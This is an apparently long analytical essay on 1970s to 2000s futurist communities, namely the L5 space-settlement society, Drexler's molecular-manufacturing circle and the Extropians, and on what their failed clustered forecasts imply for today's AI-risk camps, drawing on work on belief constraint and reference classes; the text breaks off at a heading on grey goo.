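# Earlier futurist communities as precedents for today's clustered beliefs about AI risk

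## What is being compared, and how a bundle of beliefs forms

Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, four overlapping groups, centred in the United States, expected new technology to transform human life within decades. Space-settlement advocates planned cities in orbit. A circle around the engineer Eric Drexler expected machines that would build products molecule by molecule. The Extropians hoped to defeat ageing and death, and the singularitarians expected machines more intelligent than people. Members tended to accept several of these forecasts at once, often along with a set of values, and the forecasts largely failed. People who now disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also hold clusters of beliefs, and a few of them belonged to the earlier groups. How much should the failure of those tightly clustered forecasts lower anyone's confidence in today's clusters?

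The answer depends on why the beliefs came packaged, and on whether the earlier groups are the right cases to set beside today's.

### The four communities and today's camps

Three ideas recur throughout the period. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. The singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee.

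Most of the dates below come from *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was a participant in the movement, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

- 1974: The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published "The Colonization of Space" in *Physics Today*. Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel founded the L5 Society the next year to promote his plan, and in 1987 it merged into the National Space Society.
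- 1986: Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length case for molecular manufacturing, his proposal to build large products by positioning molecules mechanically with atomic precision. He and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in the same year.
- 1988: Max More and Tom Morrow brought out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. The Extropians, who joined libertarian politics to life extension and technological optimism, started an email list in 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, and More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.
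- 1993: The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Singularitarians expected this event and worked to bring it about or to make it go well.

The same people appear in several of these entries. Drexler began as O'Neill's protégé and helped him with a prototype of an electromagnetic catapult for delivering raw materials into space, as Leachman (2013) recounts in *UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'*. He also wrote two papers on space manufacturing with Henson, in 1977 and 1979. In the 1990s the Extropians included Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Bostrom describes the single-topic groups of the 1970s and 1980s as often isolated from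 one another until the Extropy Institute brought them together, but the careers of Drexler and Henson suggest that the isolation was never complete.

Today's AI risk camps are groups of people whose views on AI timelines, danger and policy tend to go together. Pessimists think advanced AI will develop drives of its own, that people may be unable to control it, and that developers should slow down or stop. Optimists think AI will remain a tool under human control and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and some want development to go as fast as possible. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found roughly these two groupings among 111 AI experts. Individual estimates of the risk vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 95%, while Field cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as believing the risk is effectively zero.

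### How to detect a forecast bundle

A forecast bundle is a set of separate predictions and values that members of a group tend to accept or reject together. The test for one goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he used "constraint" to mean how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from knowing one of them. Constraint is a matter of degree, and a survey can measure it.

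Suppose 60% of a group accept each of three claims: people will settle space, molecular manufacturing will work, and doctors will revive cryonics patients. If members' beliefs about the three claims are independent, about 22% of the group accept all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the claims are fully bundled, the same people accept every claim, so 60% accept all three.

| Share of the group who | Claims independent | Claims fully bundled |
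|---|---|---|
| accept all three | 21.6% | 60% |
| accept one or two | 72.0% | 0% |
| reject all three | 6.4% | 40% |

Real groups fall between the columns. A survey in which 45% accepted all three claims would have found a bundle, though a loose one.

The calculation requires each person's answers to all the questions. A magazine that promoted all three ideas, or a majority in favour of each, doesn't show that the beliefs were bundled. Bundling is also hard to detect within a group when nearly all members accept each claim. If 95% accept each one, 86% would accept all three if the claims were unrelated and 95% if they were perfectly linked, and a small survey could easily miss that difference. In that case, it is more useful to compare members with outsiders.

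*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, reports a survey of 406 people on nine issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Answers on the minimum wage and on police treatment of African Americans had a correlation of 0.441, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For comparison, Joshi notes that height and weight among male students correlate at about 0.4. A single underlying factor, roughly the left–right axis, accounted for 44.2% of the variation in all nine answers. A bundle of beliefs can therefore be strong by the standards of social science and still leave more than half of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

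### Three causes of bundling

Sometimes one claim implies another, or at least makes it more likely. Converse gives the example of a government budget, where nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a better balance together. Forecasts are usually linked more loosely, but one can still be a good reason to think another more likely. Bostrom lists the revival of cryonics patients and affordable space colonisation among the things mature molecular manufacturing could make possible. Anyone who believed in Drexler's machines therefore had grounds to take both more seriously.

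A shared temperament or background can produce the same pattern without any argument connecting the claims. An engineer who grew up on science fiction may find orbital cities and the revival of frozen patients equally plausible without inferring either from the other. A commenter in *ingroup deference*, a discussion on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), suggests that the movement's members are temperamentally more open to science-fiction possibilities than other people, even before they have thought much about them.

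People also seek out others who already agree with them, a tendency sociologists call homophily, and pick up further beliefs from them. Converse thought that very few people assemble a wide-ranging belief system themselves, and that everyone else receives it in "packages" and learns which beliefs go together more readily than why. *Interdependent Diffusion* (2020) describes a simulation in which camps form and one belief comes to predict the others, even though nobody pays attention to who resembles them. Each person's existing beliefs affect which new ones they adopt, so two people who agree on a few things become more likely to agree on the next. The simulation can show only that this mechanism is possible, and historical evidence is needed to tell whether it operated among the Extropians.

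Scholars disagree about which cause matters most. Converse thought the sources of constraint were mainly social, then psychological, and least of all logical. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) instead calls coherence, the connection of beliefs through meaning, logic and causal understanding, perhaps the most fundamental constraint. Converse was writing chiefly about the voting public, and he expected people who often think about a subject to hold fewer contradictory beliefs about it. Logical implication should therefore shape the beliefs of engineers who argued about molecular machines for years more than it shaped those of his voters.

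All three causes can act on one person. Henson read Robert Heinlein's science fiction when young, and it influenced him heavily. A rock-climbing partner introduced him to O'Neill's work. In 1985 he, his second wife and their two-year-old daughter signed up with Alcor, a cryonics organisation, after Drexler convinced him that nanotechnology offered a way to make cryonics work. Drexler was a friend and co-author, so this last step involved both a personal tie and an argument from one technology to another.

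### Which causes count against a bundle

A bundle is not suspect merely because its beliefs follow from a premise, since a careful reasoner who accepted the premise would accept the rest too. If one claim guarantees another, the probability that both are true is the probability of the first. The weakness of such a bundle is that all the other beliefs depend on the premise. Joshi imagines an engineer who takes the acceleration of gravity on the Moon to be 2.62 metres per second squared when it is 1.62. All her landing calculations come out wrong, but she has made one mistake. Similarly, if molecular manufacturing fails, and cheap spaceflight and cryonic revival fail because they depended on it, the three failures count as one error with two consequences.

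Temperament and social reinforcement are different because they would lead members to accept the claims whether or not the claims were true. A hundred people who agree for these reasons provide little more evidence than one, though the claims may still be true.

Joshi extends the point to cases where two camps disagree on a list of unrelated questions. If one camp is right about all of them, the other must be wrong about all of them. Ignorance would not explain that result, because people who guess on yes-or-no questions get about half of them right and don't all give the same answers. Joshi finds it hard to name a realistic habit of mind that would lead people to false beliefs on many separate subjects. He thinks it more plausible that neither camp is right about everything, and concludes that partisans on both sides should moderate their views.

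The philosopher Brian Hedden replies, in *The Rational Partisan*, that bundles can form around the truth. He imagines a large population in which some people think for themselves and the rest copy all of an opinion leader's answers. Suppose each independent thinker has a 60% chance of being right on any one question. The chance of getting ten out of ten is then only 0.6%, but any other specific set of answers is even less likely; the chance of missing one specified question and getting the other nine right is 0.4%. The fully correct set of answers is therefore the most common one among independent thinkers, while the copiers form bundles elsewhere. On this model, a person at the centre of one of two bundles should raise their probability of being right about everything to around 50%.

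Hedden's reply helps a partisan less than it first appears to. Hedden grants that, without evidence about which bundle is more accurate, confidence on any single disputed question should fall to about 50%. For disputed forecasts, that is close to the moderation Joshi recommends. The model also assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance, which is fair where people get regular feedback, but in 1986 nobody had any feedback on molecular manufacturing. If independent thinkers are right less than half the time, the same mathematics implies that the largest cluster will form around the set of answers that are all false.

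Beliefs shaped by temperament can be partly defended. Joshi notes that if some people react more strongly to threats than others, this misleads them only if the world is less dangerous than they feel it to be. The commenter in *ingroup deference* similarly argues that if science-fiction possibilities keep coming true, people disposed to take them seriously deserve more trust. This defence is sound, but it requires evidence that people with the temperament in question have been right before.

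### Telling the causes apart

When one belief implies another, the overlap between the people who hold them is lopsided. If molecular manufacturing implies cheap spaceflight, almost nobody will accept the first and reject the second, but plenty of people may expect cheap spaceflight from better rockets and have no opinion about molecular machines. Implication also shows when new evidence undermines the premise, because people who held the conclusion only for that reason should then drop it or find a new reason for it.

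If temperament explains why these beliefs cluster, the cluster should appear in people before they join the group and in people who never join. The beliefs should also be less strongly correlated among people with similar dispositions and training.

Social reinforcement, by contrast, tightens the bundle after people join. New positions spread from leaders to members, who can list the group's beliefs but can't explain how they connect. Hedden adds a test based on how answers are distributed. If people copy the whole set of beliefs, many will give identical answers and few will give nearly identical ones, whereas if they think independently, the number of people will fall gradually as their answers differ more from the most common set. He concedes that the two patterns would be harder to tell apart if people copied their leader on most questions but not all.

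Comparing groups is a further way to check whether beliefs must go together, since a combination that feels inevitable to insiders may not occur elsewhere. Converse points to the Shakers, a celibate religious sect that withdrew from the world much as the Amish did, yet prized technological progress and built a prototype of the washing machine. Among transhumanists, enthusiasm for human enhancement evidently did not require libertarian politics. Bostrom records that More later distanced himself from Extropian libertarianism, and that the sociologist James Hughes combined the same enthusiasm with social-democratic economics.

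Such tests are possible for the Extropians because their email list survives. *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announces a searchable archive of some 256,000 messages, enough to trace when frequent posters took up each claim and whom they had been talking to. The archive does not capture members who read the list but never posted.

### Reference classes and the problem of choosing one

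A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. An engineer who wants to know how long a bridge will take to build can look up similar bridges, start from their average and adjust for whatever is unusual about this one. A researcher applying this method to AI would find earlier groups with bundled forecasts, count how often those forecasts came true, and use that rate as a starting point for judging today's camps.

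The weak point of reasoning from a reference class is the choice of class, because any case belongs to many. Both pessimists about AI and optimists who expect abundance resemble small technological movements that expected a total transformation. Both camps also belong among forecasters of AI progress, and Bostrom acknowledges that many of these were too optimistic about the timescale in the field's early years. But the pessimists also belong among scientists who warn about their own field, since they include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in AI. And forecasts that extrapolate growth in computing power belong with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, which held for decades. Each class suggests a different starting rate, so a critic who has already settled on a conclusion can pick the class that supports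 it.

One way to limit that freedom is to choose the class by how people reason. The essay *futurist predictions* compares the records of well-known futurists and finds that the poor predictors relied on a single big idea and seldom seriously studied their past errors, while the relatively accurate ones understood their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. On this approach, what someone did after a forecast failed matters more than whether they once posted to the Extropians' list.

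The four communities amount to fewer than four independent trials, because they shared members and several of their forecasts relied on molecular manufacturing. The number of trials affects the estimated chance that the next case will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from few observations, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so the chance is one in six after four independent failures but one in three after a single failure. The sample may also be skewed towards failure, since a forecast that comes true quickly becomes common knowledge and its early believers no longer look like a movement. Hedden notices the same effect in politics, where questions on which both sides agree stop looking political.

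## Space settlement and the L5 Society, 1974 to 1987

The oldest of the four communities grew out of a physics exercise. In autumn 1969, Gerard O'Neill asked some of his first-year students at Princeton whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. Their calculations suggested that a steel shell several miles across, spinning in space to imitate gravity, could hold soil, air and a large population. O'Neill spent the next five years working out where the materials would come from, what they would cost and how soon people could move in.

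### O'Neill's plan

O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, restricted himself to the materials and technology of the 1970s. His main economy was to take 98% of the first colony's mass from the Moon, whose weak gravity makes lifting a kilogram to the building site at least twenty times cheaper in energy than lifting it from Earth. The site was L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally distant from the Earth and the Moon, where an object can stay indefinitely without using fuel. The work would go in stages:

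1. Rockets carry about 10,000 tons of machinery, food and liquid hydrogen from Earth to the Moon and to L5.
2. On the Moon, an electromagnetic track, later known as a mass driver, accelerates small buckets at about 29 times Earth's gravity. After eight seconds and ten kilometres each bucket reaches escape speed, releases nine kilograms of lunar material and returns for another load. One bucket leaves every second.
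3. Workers at L5 use solar power to refine the material into aluminium, glass and oxygen. They combine the oxygen with hydrogen from Earth to make water.
4. They build a pair of cylinders and set them spinning. People on the inner surface feel their normal weight if a cylinder of radius *r* turns once every 2π√(*r*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity on Earth. That is about 20 seconds for the first model, with a radius of 100 metres, and nearly two minutes for the largest, with a radius of 3,200 metres.
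5. The first colony makes parts for a second, which houses at least ten times as many people for about the same money. Later colonies mine the asteroids, and each builds another colony in six years.

O'Neill estimated that if work began promptly, a space colony for 10,000 people could be ready as early as 1988, one for 100,000 to 200,000 in 1996, one for up to 2 million in 2002 and one for up to 20 million in 2008. Nobody has built any of them.

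At first O'Neill proposed few goods for the colonies to sell. In his article he mentioned high-strength crystals and titanium products, and called the idea speculative. In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser had proposed satellites that would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth. *Reaching for the High Frontier*, Michaud's (1986) history of the American pro-space movement, describes how O'Neill combined this idea with his own while briefing NASA planners in 1974 and 1975, soon after an oil embargo had made energy a national worry. The colonists would build the satellites from lunar material and pay for the colony by exporting power. In February 1976 O'Neill (1976) told readers of *The Futurist* that such a colony could be in orbit by 1990.

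In 1975 testimony to Congress, republished by the National Space Society, O'Neill valued the first colony's output at $40 billion to $160 billion a year. He based this estimate on what it would cost to launch similar products from Earth. The calculation therefore assumed that somebody wanted very large structures in high orbit and would otherwise have paid to launch them.

### Cheap and frequent launches

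Even with material from the Moon, O'Neill's plan required costly transport from Earth, which took up $17.3 billion of his $30.7 billion budget, in 1972 dollars. He assumed that rockets using the engines of the Space Shuttle, the reusable spacecraft NASA was then developing, would carry cargo to L5 for $425 a pound. If transport had been ten times as expensive, the total would have been about $186 billion, more than five times his figure for the whole Apollo programme.

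Other engineers estimated higher costs even with cheap launches. O'Neill told Congress that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had estimated the first colony at $200 billion, then at $140 billion after removing an unnecessary launch system. He described his own version as "spartan", with colonists breathing oxygen without nitrogen and construction crews not rotating home. *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter in the report of a 1975 summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center, allowed 22 years from the decision to the last arrivals. It also added a 10-million-tonne shield against cosmic rays, twenty times the mass of O'Neill's first colony. The chapter listed the behaviour of closed ecosystems and the effects of space on an ordinary population as critical gaps in knowledge, so cheap rockets alone would not have been enough.

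The study's economic case also depended heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which planners mark down future income. According to *Space Settlements*, the full report, the benefits of the power satellites would exceed the programme's costs by 50% at a discount rate of 8%, but by only 2% at a rate of 10%.

A third summer study, in 1977, produced the most detailed timetable. In *Brief History of the L5 Society*, Brandt-Erichsen (1994), a former officer of the society, says the project could have started in 1985 and had three power satellites working by 1992 if the Shuttle made launches much cheaper and flew 60 times a year. NASA's plans were on a similar scale. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cites a forecast of 582 flights by five Shuttles, before counting any flights for a colony. A Wikipedia biography of O'Neill,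 copied by Knowledge (XXG), compares the price in his 1977 book with later prices.

| The Space Shuttle | Expected in the 1970s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a launch | $10 million | $38 million as a subsidised price in 1981; up to $180 million at full cost in 1985 |
| Flights in a year | 60 | 9 in the busiest year, 1985 |
| Flights in total | 582 | 135 by retirement in 2011 |

Consumer prices rose by nearly 80% between 1977 and 1985. After adjusting for inflation, the highest estimate of the cost of a launch was about ten times what O'Neill had expected.

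The launch figures came from NASA, and enthusiasts weren't the only people who believed them. In January 1976 John Yardley, who ran the agency's space flight programme, said it would be "a cinch" to inhabit L5 and that a colony of 10,000 could exist by 1990 with enough public support. In the terms set out earlier, the missed dates for the first colony, the later colonies and the power satellites largely count as the results of a single error about launch costs. O'Neill's supporters still deserve some of the blame, because they based their timetable on an untested vehicle, and Michaud reports that most outside observers thought their economics optimistic.

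### An answer to *The Limits to Growth*

The plan appealed to people who had little interest in rockets because it was an answer to *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Researchers at MIT had built a computer model of population, farm output, industry, pollution and resource depletion for the book. They concluded that the Earth could not support the growth rates of the time much beyond 2100, and that people would have to restrain their numbers and their production. The Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, sponsored the work.

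O'Neill agreed that growth on a finite Earth would run into limits, but denied that people had to stay on Earth. He took a deliberately extreme case in which population kept growing at 1.98% a year. After a little over 500 years there would be 20,000 times as many people, and he calculated that the asteroids held enough material to house them all. O'Neill knew that space settlement would only postpone the limit, and he hoped that population growth would slow long before people reached it.

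The debate became political over who would enforce restraint. *Premature Prophets*, a book review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's view that society would have to re-examine individual freedoms to see which were defensible. O'Neill promised to raise living standards and protect the biosphere "without recourse to repression". He also expected colonies to be small, self-governing and culturally varied. One of the L5 Society's slogans was "decentralize — get off the planet".

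Brandt-Erichsen recalls that members in the 1970s really expected to live in space themselves. O'Neill calculated that around the year 2000 a family of three could emigrate on one or two years' salary. Brandt-Erichsen had previously worked for Zero Population Growth, which campaigned for smaller families, but he found that cause negative, and O'Neill gave him something to support. Members like him connected one engineering proposal to the fate of the Earth, the future of liberty and where they would live in old age.

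Cheap colonies would have weakened the case for strict limits, so some of these forecasts were logically connected. Their connection to politics was weaker. *Premature Prophets* points out that an early colony would have confined its residents far more tightly than anything the Club of Rome proposed. Supporters of the L5 Society ranged from the conservative senator Barry Goldwater to Timothy Leary, the former professor who had promoted LSD. Leary campaigned for what he called SMI²LE (space migration, intelligence increase and life extension), a program close to what the Extropians later wanted. O'Neill kept his distance from Leary. This mix of supporters suggests that enthusiasm for space predicted a dislike of limits quite well but party politics rather badly, although surveys did find an unusually high share of libertarians among members.

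### The L5 Society

Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel were married and running a small electronics firm in Tucson, Arizona, when they read O'Neill's article. They presented a paper on space farming at his 1975 conference. That August they incorporated the L5 Society and wrote to O'Neill's mailing list. Their newsletter, *L5 News*, gave the society's long-range goal as "to disband the Society in a mass meeting at L5".

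Michaud counts 126 L5 Society members in November 1975, about 3,000 in 1978 and about 9,500 in 1984. The historian Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, says membership never exceeded about 5,000. Michaud's figures are more persuasive for the later years, since he was writing at the time and describes a successful mail campaign after 1980. Of the members McCray describes, more than two-thirds were under 35, most were single men, and about 70% had degrees.

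The rallying cry was "L5 by '95", according to a review of McCray's *The Visioneers* in The Space Review, though others remember it as "L5 in '95". That target was seven years later than O'Neill's earliest date of 1988.

The society's best-known victory was against the Moon Treaty, which a United Nations committee completed in July 1979. The treaty declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. L5's leaders feared that it would discourage private mining and permit warrantless searches of settlements. They hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, who trained volunteers to brief congressional staff. The volunteers included Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson. In November two senior senators urged the State Department not to sign the treaty, and the United States never did.

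Members took this as proof of their influence, but Thomas Heppenheimer, an early activist, called L5 "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud is also sceptical. He argues that Congress worried chiefly that the treaty would set a precedent for mining the seabed, and that hardly anyone lobbied in its favour. His explanation fits the evidence better than the members' does.

The society had no such ally in its next campaign. In January 1980 the Carter administration cut $5.5 million for research on solar power satellites from its budget. The society organised volunteers to phone one another and then Congress, and one senator changed his vote, but a House subcommittee refused the money. That summer the Department of Energy concluded that the country's existing options for generating electricity appeared adequate. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against funding development of the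 satellites for a decade. Because the satellites were supposed to pay for the colonies, Brandt-Erichsen treats this defeat, eight years before the first date O'Neill gave, as the end of any hope of reaching L5 soon.

The society continued to grow afterwards, but its literature mentioned colonies less and less. It backed a government space station and commercial projects, and some leading members supported missile defence in orbit. In 1987 the society merged with the National Space Institute, a more conventional body that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had helped to found in 1974. The National Space Society's *The Merger* (2012) describes difficult negotiations between two organisations with very different cultures.

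### From space colonies to molecular machines

As a student at MIT, Drexler commented on a draft of O'Neill's article, and he became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. In a 1977 essay he predicted that he probably wouldn't die on this planet. He was also designing solar sails, sheets of very thin metal that sunlight would push through space. Distillations' *A Future without Limits* traces his interest in new manufacturing methods to those sheets. By 1981 he had published his first paper on building with molecules, and he stayed on L5's board for several more years. He therefore began to change subjects near the height of the space movement, not in response to a missed date.

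Peterson, who had a degree in chemical engineering from MIT, made the same move. McCray writes that when she and Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, they recruited first among space enthusiasts. Jim Bennett, a space entrepreneur who had been active in L5 and helped them start the institute, said they used L5 as "a mine for lessons learned" and wanted something less like a mass movement.

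Henson left the clearest record of a change of mind. In *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology* (Henson 1989), a post to the online discussion network Usenet, he wrote that he no longer expected any significant number of people to reach space by "conventional" means. He thought that breakthrough kept getting further away, probably beyond his natural lifespan, while nanotechnology seemed to be getting closer. He called the change "a wrenching readjustment of my world view" and said it had taken years.

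Henson's new argument rested on assemblers, proposed molecular machines that could build other structures, including copies of themselves. Bacteria in good conditions double in about 20 minutes. If assemblers could do the same, and planning and transport made industry as a whole 10,000 times slower, capital would still double about every 139 days. O'Neill had needed a government to pay for the first colony and had then expected mass emigration. Henson thought the few people who wanted to go would become rich enough to pay for themselves. He doubted that 10,000 people worldwide would board a starship. He also expected cell-repair machines to keep travellers young and revive cryonics patients, the prospect that had already led him to sign up with Alcor.

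When Henson lost confidence in the old route to space, he still wanted to live there and adopted another route. We would expect this if the wish to live in space came before the arguments. But he was also reasoning from a premise, since every gain he listed depended on assemblers. He added that nanotechnology had come to the National Space Society's attention only when Drexler spoke at its latest annual meeting. In his account, leaders and friends took up the idea first, and most members heard of it later.

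### McCray's comparison of O'Neill and Drexler

McCray calls both men "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer", meaning people who imagine a society transformed by technology, do detailed design work to support the vision, and promote it to the public and funders. Their careers match closely. O'Neill published his technical article in 1974, then published a popular book and founded a private institute in 1977. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, then published a popular book and founded an institute in 1986. Both drew wide press coverage and enthusiastic followers, and later lost control of their subject.

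The dates support the parallel, with a gap of seven to nine years. The parallel is weaker as evidence of a general law, because the cases are not independent. Drexler learned the work as O'Neill's assistant, and may have followed a similar course because he had watched O'Neill's. The two programmes also faced different obstacles. O'Neill's needed public money and cheap rockets. Drexler raised money from software entrepreneurs and programmers, but scientists doubted that his machines could work.

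Only a handful of the thousands of members are documented as having moved from one movement to the other. Others kept working on space. For example, rocket motor technology from Bennett's later company was used in SpaceShipOne, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004. The methods carried over more fully than the members did. Drexler's circle kept the detailed calculations, the popular book and the independent institute, but dropped the mass membership.

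The beliefs no longer relied on power satellites or a large government programme, but the rejection of limits survived, along with the reasoning behind it. O'Neill expected colonies to double every six years, and Henson expected industry based on assemblers to double more than twice a year. In both forecasts, self-reproducing equipment turns a small beginning into abundance, and both depend on a first working unit that nobody has yet built.

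## The argument for molecular manufacturing and grey goo, 1981 to 2000

Drexler made his case for a self-copying machine in three publications. *Molecular engineering* (1981), a four-page article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described a route from biochemistry to machines that put individual molecules in place. *Engines of Creation* (1986) extended the route to machines that copy themselves, and the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied many of the calculations.

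The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler proposed starting instead with the molecular machinery already found in living cells.

### From designed proteins to assemblers

Put together, the article and the 1986 book give this argument:

1. Biochemists learn to design proteins, the chain molecules that do most of the work in cells, so that each chain folds into a planned shape. Bacteria with artificial genes then manufacture them.
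2. The proteins drift about in water until matching surfaces meet and stick. In this way they assemble themselves into machines with motors, bearings and clamps.
3. The protein machines carry out mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding reactive molecules to chosen sites.
4. They use it to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials such as diamond, which can work without water and in extreme heat or cold.
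5. Some of these new machines are assemblers. They follow a program, can bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern", and can therefore build more assemblers.
6. The assemblers double in number with each round of copying, until there are enough of them to make large objects quickly.

Self-assembly had the strongest evidence. Biologists had already separated the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, into more than 50 molecules and watched them reassemble into working ribosomes in a test tube.

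Drexler argued that protein design was feasible because there are so many possible sequences. A protein 1,000 amino acids long can have any of about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Nobody could yet predict how natural proteins fold, but he thought design would be easier, because evolution does not select for predictable folding and an engineer can pick unusually stable shapes. In a 1988 note, he reported that chemists had since designed a small protein from scratch. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. He had been right about design, although this protein was far simpler than a machine.

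The steps after that relied on analogies between parts of cells and parts of factories. Drexler compared the rotary motor that drives a bacterium to an electric motor, collagen fibres to cables, and the genetic system to the punched tape that controls a machine tool. He argued that a sceptic had to believe that protein design would stay impossible indefinitely, that complex machines could not be made of protein, or that protein machines could not build their successors. He thought such a claim would need "some general principle precluding success", and he could not see what that principle might be.

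This reasoning put the burden of proof on sceptics, and it is the weakest part of the case. A project can fail because of many particular difficulties without breaking any general principle. The chance of success also falls with each step a project needs. If each of the six steps independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 53%, and at 70% each it is 12%. Marvin Minsky, who wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, recognised this danger and compared forecasting to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning". He thought Drexler had met it by giving each step several supports. For example, if proteins proved too hard to design, engineers could use another chain molecule that folded more predictably. Such alternatives improve the odds of the early steps, but every version still requires a working assembler.

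### What *Nanosystems* added

By the early 1990s Drexler could point to calculations about how a finished molecular machine would behave. In *Nanotech*, a *Wired* article, Platt (1993) describes him designing a robot arm of about four million atoms with Ralph Merkle, who ran a nanotechnology project at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Their computer simulations indicated that the structures would be stable. According to Platt, sceptical chemists admitted that the bearings and gears would work if somebody could push the atoms into place. Nobody could do this, because the smallest control devices were still 1,000 times too big to move single atoms in three dimensions. Merkle compared using the best microscopes of the day to building a wristwatch "with a sharpened stick".

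Sympathetic readers noticed the same gap. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credited *Nanosystems* with a persuasive argument that assemblers were feasible, but said it gave no design for one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, judged that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. Zyvex, a Texas company founded to develop molecular manufacturing, summarised the book as finding "no known physical reason" that people could not master the technology. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides objected that the word "assembler" only named something nobody knew how to do. All of them could be right, since a machine can be physically possible but out of reach for centuries.

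Drexler answered the charge that such forecasts were mere speculation by arguing that, although nobody can know a scientific discovery in advance, an engineer can often show that a design will work without knowing everything about it. To trust a bridge, for example, you only need to know that the load on a cable is below its breaking strength. He also cited Leonardo da Vinci, who understood geometry and leverage well enough to design sound gears and ball bearings, but whose flying machines were unsound because nobody understood aerodynamics. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that assemblers were like Leonardo's gears, since the physics of ordinary matter was well known.

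The comparison with Leonardo is fair about feasibility, but it doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive. People took some three hundred years to build the ball bearings he had drawn, yet Drexler expected molecular technology to spread across the world within ten to fifty years.

### Six promises from one machine

If assemblers worked, many other advances seemed to follow. In his foreword, Minsky went from "atom-stacking" machines to stronger materials, and from there to better spacecraft, devices that repair cells, the reversal of ageing, and intelligent machines. Drexler's 1981 article had already included the repair of frozen tissue. Each of these advances depended on the assembler, or would at least be much easier with it, but most also required something else.

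| Promise | What assemblers would provide | What else had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Factories that copy themselves and need almost no labour | Energy and raw materials are cheap |
| Spaceflight | Very light, strong engines and hulls | Little beyond ordinary rocket engineering |
| Powerful computers | Three-dimensional circuits with parts a few atoms wide | Engineers can design the circuits and keep them cool |
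| Cell repair | Machines small enough to work inside cells | Doctors know what to repair |
| Revival from cryonics | Machines that record and rebuild frozen tissue | Freezing preserves the structures that hold memory |
| AI | Huge numbers of fast processors | Somebody works out how to make them think |

The closest connection was to spaceflight, where molecular manufacturing offered O'Neill's followers a new way to get the cheap launches they had waited for. Diamond fibre would be more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Drexler imagined workers growing a rocket engine in a vat of fluid. In his account, a "seed" containing the plans attracts assemblers, which link up into a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Pumps then replace the surplus assemblers with fuel and dissolved raw materials. The assemblers in the scaffold build the engine around themselves from diamond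 and sapphire, seal it and float away. The process takes less than a day, and the engine has over 90% less mass than a metal one. A later book from Drexler's circle explains, in the chapter *The Spiral of Capability*, that a spacecraft made this way could reach orbit without dropping boosters and tanks.

The argument that cryonics patients could be revived had more steps. Molecular devices would take frozen tissue apart layer by layer and record its structure. A computer would work out how the tissue had been arranged before ice crystals displaced it, and other devices would rebuild it that way. Drexler thought this possible even in the brain. Where two nerve cells meet, the structures on either side of the gap match, so the computer could tell which surfaces belonged together after ice had pushed them apart. He described this as tissue repair and did not mention cryonics by name, but he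 said it had consequences for preserving biological material at the time, which readers could apply to cryonics.

AI had the loosest connection. Drexler calculated that a simple mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide would fit into a hundredth of a cubic micron, far smaller than a bacterium. He expected molecular engineers to build computers smaller than a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and a million times faster. Speed alone would not make such a computer intelligent. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, acknowledged that computer power had grown 10,000-fold in twenty years while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". AI might also run on ordinary chips, made without assemblers.

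These links explain much of the clustering without appeal to temperament or social pressure. But the table shows how someone could accept the assembler and still doubt cryonics or AI. If members of these groups rarely made such distinctions, something besides logic contributed to the clustering.

### The grey goo arithmetic

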